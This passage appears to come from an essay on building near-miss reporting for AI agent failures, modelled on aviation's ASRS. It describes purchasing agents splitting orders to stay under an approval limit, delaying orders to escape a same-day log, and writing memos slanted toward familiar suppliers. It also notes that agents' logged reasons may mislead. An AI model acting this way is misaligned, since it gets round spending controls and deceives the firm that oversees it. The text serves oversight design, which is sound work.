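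Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains why people in aviation report their own mistakes. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation won't have their license suspended for it, although the FAA may still take other action. Former pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports and can call the person who filed one for details. A reporting system for AI failures could copy most of this.

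| In aviation | For the purchasing agents |
|---|---|
| Reports cover hazards as well as events | An employee reports a catalog that advises keeping orders under $10,000, even if no agent has split one |
| Reporting a mistake brings limited immunity | An agent's admission of a mistake never lowers its training score |
| Analysts call the pilot back | Analysts replay the episode from a saved point |
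| Analysts remove names | The record keeps the model version, tools, instructions, summaries and blocked action, but not suppliers or prices |

The first row would help because the firm's four seeds may not include the catalog that causes some of the split orders. A low score would discourage everything the agent did in the episode, including admitting the mistake. The firm can still use the report to write new training tasks, as long as it scores what agents do in those tasks and not what they confess.

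The firm would face the same weaknesses that affect near-miss reports. Tamuz warns that the number of reports rises and falls with the incentive to report, so it can't serve as a failure rate. Automatic surveillance counts more reliably but reveals less about causes. An agent's log provides both a count and a full record of what happened, though the reasons an agent writes down may mislead. Narrow definitions can also hide danger. Air traffic controllers did not report one near miss over LaGuardia Airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. A log of same-day orders would similarly omit an agent that waits until morning.

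Noticing a danger helps only if someone acts on it. ASRS analysts saw from reports that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

### Pooling failures among firms

The firm's own log is small, but other firms that use the same model may be seeing the same failures. If twenty firms of the same size each found four split orders a month, together they would have fifty within three weeks, while one firm alone would need a year. The cases come in clusters, so each firm would see only about 1.2 separate incidents a month, but the twenty together would see 24. If one trigger is behind a quarter of all incidents, the chance that none of those 24 contains it is 0.1%, compared with 32% for four independent seeds. The firms could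 also hold out all of one firm's cases as a test.

Pooling may help even more with the slanted memos, because a supplier that is new to one firm is often already used by another. If agents at both firms rate the same supplier from equivalent records, and the rating is consistently higher at the firm that already uses it, the firms have found the slant without asking a reviewer. The pool would also include how suppliers performed for one firm after another had rejected them, which no single firm can know.

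There are three main obstacles.

- **Confidentiality.** Transcripts contain prices, suppliers' names and staff emails, and firms that compete may not be allowed to share some of this. Removing names also removes useful information. ASRS conceals which airline a report concerns, so an airline can't use it to find faults in its own procedures. Some hospital blood services solve this with a shared database in which each hospital sees its own reports and the pooled data, but no other hospital's reports.
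- **Liability.** A log of broken purchasing rules is useful to anyone who sues the firm. Tamuz describes a Denver program for doctors' offices whose designers expected a legal challenge and worked to keep serial numbers and computer identifiers from linking reports to particular errors.
- **Differing settings.** A $16,000 order needs approval at this firm but not at one with a $25,000 limit. The same transcript is then a failure in one place and good work in another, so each record needs the rule that applied.

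Firms could avoid much of this by sharing staged scenarios instead of transcripts. A scenario with invented goods, an absent manager and a stated limit reveals little about the firm that wrote it, and other firms can substitute their own limit. If agents fail in 20% of runs, another firm can try the scenario within an hour or two. This works better for orders split to stay under a limit than for failures that depend on days of history, which are hard to rewrite without losing what caused them.

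In 2026 the best-documented exchange of AI transcripts was between a developer, Anthropic, and an outside evaluator, METR. If customers pooled their transcripts, they would need a neutral host, as NASA is for pilots' safety reports. They would also need a way to report directly to the developer, since only the developer can correct the model for everyone. The developer may not welcome a growing archive of its model's failures, so customers might have to write the arrangement into their contracts.

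### Giving up some of the gains

Holding orders, hiding suppliers' names and adding checkpoints may seem to defeat the purpose of using agents, which is to get work done without supervising every step. Each restriction does stop some good work too, and a firm that required approval for everything might gain little over purchasing by hand.

The restrictions can be narrower, though. Only 2% of the firm's episodes involve purchases between $10,000 and $20,000, and the hold would interrupt about 0.1% of all episodes. If an hour of an employee's time costs $60, the 17 hours come to about $1,000 a month, or $220 for each split order stopped. If an unapproved laptop order usually does less than $220 of harm, the firm should accept the failure. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that the employee whose work is easier to measure and reward should have more freedom. The firm could let the invoice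 agents work almost unsupervised and limit the agents whose work it can't grade. It can loosen a hold if a year of records contains few real attempts.

Failure C is still the hardest case, because the firm wanted the memos to show good judgment about suppliers. Handing the ratings back to employees would be expensive and might not help, since the reviewers themselves prefer the slanted memo 60% of the time. Hiding the supplier's name is easy and would reduce the bias whether an agent or a person assigns the rating.
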